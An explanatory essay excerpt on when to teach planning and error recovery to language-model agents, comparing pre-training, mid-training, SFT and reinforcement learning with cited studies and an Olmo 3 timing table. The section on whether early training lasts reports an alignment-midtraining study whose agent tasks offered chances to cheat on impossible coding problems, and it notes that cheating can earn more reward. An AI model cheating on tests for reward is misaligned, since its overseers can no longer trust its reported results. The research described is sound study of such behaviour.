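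Predicting which individual problems will improve is much harder. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using mathematics problems that the models rarely solved before training. Separate runs on the same model tended to fix the same problems, so the gains were largely predictable in principle. But measurements made before training, including the model's own success rate, explained only 30% of the predictable variation for one model and 24% for the other. The gains of one existing post-trained version of the same model were a better predictor. A developer adapting a popular released model can often find such a version and test it on the tasks that matter.

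Planning is also a problem because often no program can check a plan. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) instead measures how well a base model distinguishes better answers from worse ones. In a test on health questions, this score roughly predicted how three models ranked after reinforcement learning with written marking criteria. Three models are too few to establish the method, but it could suit plans that need an expert's judgment because a test suite can't check them.

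### The costs of acting early

The elapsed times for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 give an idea of how long a developer would wait to see the final effect of changing each stage:

| Earliest stage changed | Time to repeat it and the later stages |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 54 days |
| Mid-training | 9.5 days |
| SFT | 7 days |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 days |

These totals leave out preference tuning, which adds several days to every row except the last. Changing mid-training takes only two and a half days longer than changing SFT, so time is mainly an argument against changing pre-training. For mid-training, the data may be a bigger obstacle than the time, because 100 billion tokens take far more work to generate and check than a few thousand demonstrations.

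Kang and colleagues ran each recipe at least four times, and each reinforcement learning run took up to five days. Comparing ten mid-training mixes that carefully would take at least 40 runs. Shortcuts can reduce the delay but may mislead, as the SFT scores did in their experiments.

Poor data can also do more damage early in training. When Men and colleagues' training data contained eight kinds of poor plan for every four good ones, success on medium and long tasks fell almost to zero, and drawing more samples did not help. Recorded agent attempts often contain detours and bad decisions, so a developer who adds them to pre-training may also teach the model to repeat those mistakes.

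Starting reinforcement learning early can limit its gains. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where they pre-trained chess models of different sizes and applied reinforcement learning at many points. For first-attempt success, their fitted formula puts the best share of compute for reinforcement learning at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million. For success within 16 attempts, the larger models often benefited more from using the compute for further pre-training.

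Most developers start from a released model and can't change its pre-training. If they have its weights, they can still add a mid-training stage, as Runwal and colleagues did with about 27 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues used a tenth as many tokens, but their mid-training made the models worse at following instructions until post-training restored that ability.

Starting in mid-training, rather than waiting for post-training, can reduce forgetting or cause it. Wang and colleagues found that post-training a 14-billion-parameter model as a coding agent lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming, from 37.2% to 24.1%. When the model was mid-trained first, it scored 35.2% after the same post-training. But Runwal and colleagues found that mid-training made one model much worse at retrieving information from long texts.

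### Whether early training lasts

Later training may also weaken what a model learned earlier. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested this for good and bad behavior. The researchers took a pre-trained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. One trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing fictional AI systems that choose to behave well. Another trained on the same amount of text about AI systems that behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

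On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the three versions still ranked in the expected order after post-training. In conversations, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests. In agent tasks, which included chances to cheat on impossible coding problems, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

OpenAI says the effects tend to disappear after reasoning post-training. But the difference on the multiple-choice questions remained afterward, so part of the failure may be that the lesson never carried over to agent tasks. The experiment also used only one kind of document and did not test adding the documents during pre-training. It is evidence against assuming that early lessons about conduct will last, but it does not rule that out.

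Planning and recovery may last better because later training often rewards them. If an agent fixes its code after a failed test and then passes, reinforcement learning makes that kind of repair more likely. Training on mathematics problems doesn't reward honesty about a mistake, and an agent that cheats on a coding task may get more reward than one that doesn't. The form of the training may matter too, since OpenAI's documents described how other AI systems behaved, while a recovery demonstration contains the actions the agent should take.

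Wang and colleagues' result fits this account, since their mid-training still improved software repair after post-training. But a skill can also fade, as subgoal setting did for Llama in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues. When a model solves most training tasks on the first try, it gets almost no reward for recovering from mistakes. So a developer who teaches planning early still needs later training tasks on which planning helps.

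### The case for waiting

Developers have a particular reason to delay training for recovery, because the errors a model makes change as it improves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of errors and corrections soon becomes out of date, and their method collects errors from the current model during reinforcement learning. Developers writing examples for mid-training would have to predict the model's mistakes before it has been through post-training.

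There is also evidence that demonstrations late in training can be enough to teach recovery. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, 2025) used LoRA to fine-tune agents on more than 50,000 attempts that included recovery from tool failures such as timeouts, and the recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86%. The finished agent could also look up similar failures in a bank of more than 55 examples, so training may not account for the whole gain. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, LoRA failed to teach correction to a model that had not been trained on any corrections. Vuddanti's agents already recovered nearly a quarter of the time before fine-tuning.

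In IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*, Bharat Runwal argues that mid-training and reinforcement learning "are not interchangeable stages". This is a reason not to rely on reinforcement learning alone, but a weaker reason to train for planning and recovery before SFT, because Runwal and colleagues did not test whether SFT on the same examples would have worked as well.

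For agents like A and B, a developer can try the cheap options first and repeat the measurements after each one. If several hundred varied demonstrations leave H(0) at zero, or the agent recovers only from the errors it was shown, that is a reason to move to mid-training. Starting with mid-training makes more sense for agent C, especially if it lacks knowledge that many different tasks require. If the missing knowledge is narrow, such as how one company's orders relate to its shipments, a page of documentation in the prompt might be enough.
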